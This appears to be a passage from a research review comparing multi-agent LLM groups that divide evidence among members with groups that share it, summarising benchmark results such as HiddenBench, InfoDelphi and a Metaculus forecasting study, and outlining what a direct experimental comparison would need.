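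Dividing evidence may still help, because the outcome depends on what agents do with their private facts. He et al. ran Qwen3.8-27B on the HiddenBench tasks with several procedures. Groups that debated for two rounds were right 68.8% of the time. Groups whose members forwarded their private facts were right 95.9% of the time, slightly more often than a fully informed agent with the same computing budget (94.2%). Consilience's groups matched or beat full information on 11 of 12 models.

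InfoDelphi also found, within a single experiment, that groups with divided evidence did better than groups with shared evidence when agents exchanged reasons, but worse when they exchanged only forecasts and yes-or-no answers.

Agents may also need to ask for what they lack. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of answers and the other knew which entry was needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked first, but only 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the question. Gemma often left the question out of its message, so asking first didn't help it. Asking also requires an agent to know what is missing. In the factory example, A would have to suspect that a permit matters before asking C about it.

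Another difference is that HiddenBench's shared evidence is designed to mislead. InfoDelphi shares the documents that best match the question, which will more often point to the right answer. Its agents then use their private documents to refine a reasonable forecast rather than overturn a wrong one.

The studies also use different comparisons. HiddenBench compares a group with divided information to single agents that have all the facts, whereas InfoDelphi's main test compares it to a group where every member has all the information. A group with equal inputs may gain little from discussion and still reach a good answer. On six sets of tasks where every agent had the same information, He and colleagues found that three common group methods did no better than a majority vote with the same computing budget. This is a reason to skip the discussion, but it doesn't show that taking documents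 away from agents would improve the vote.

| Experiment | Shared evidence | What agents exchange | Divided evidence | Everyone has everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 15 models | Misleading | Short messages | 30.1% correct | 80.7% correct (single agent) |
| He and colleagues, same tasks | Misleading | Private facts | 95.9% correct | 94.2% correct (single agent) |
| InfoDelphi | Most relevant documents | Forecasts and reasons | Brier 0.178; 0.189 over three runs | Brier 0.193 (group) |
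| InfoDelphi without reasons | Most relevant documents | Forecasts only | Brier 0.211 | Brier 0.193 (group, with reasons) |

### What a direct comparison would need

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) came closest to the right design. Groups of three agents forecast the answers to 202 Metaculus questions. Each group was either three copies of one model or a mix of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents either all received the same three pieces of background information or received a different one of the three each. They made forecasts, read each other's reasons and revised their forecasts.

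The table gives the log loss, which penalises confident wrong forecasts heavily. Lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Same model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Groups with divided information ended slightly ahead in both comparisons, but they had also started ahead, and the researchers didn't test that difference. Discussion didn't help groups of copies. It helped mixed groups about equally whether their information was divided or shared, although only the gain with shared information was statistically significant.

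The experiment can't settle the question because the background information didn't measurably improve the agents' individual forecasts. If a document barely helps the agent that has it, withholding it or passing it on makes little difference. A better test would first confirm that a single agent does better with all the documents than with some of them.

*TeamGym* (2026) uses decisions from law, finance, medicine and software in which certain facts are known to matter. It compares a single agent that has all these facts with a group whose members each have some of them, and with a group that must find them in longer source material. This separates failures to communicate the facts from failures to find them. Adding a group whose members all have every fact would directly test equal against divided inputs.

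Such a test would need to use the same model, questions and computing budget in both groups, and run each version many times. It should include cases where shared evidence misleads and cases where it helps, with and without a procedure that makes agents state their private facts. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) recommends varying who holds which evidence and checking whether it reached the discussion. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

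Researchers should also record each agent's answer before discussion. They could then measure *s*² and *r* directly and see whether dividing the documents made the agents' mistakes different enough to offset their larger size.

A test with fixed documents would still miss the differences that agents create by searching. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), 32 agents wrote their own queries, so some useful paragraphs reached several agents and others reached none. With Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, a system that controlled which messages agents passed on raised accuracy by 19 to 32 points in groups without a leader. Letting agents search for themselves in the test would show whether they find different enough evidence without anyone dividing it for them.
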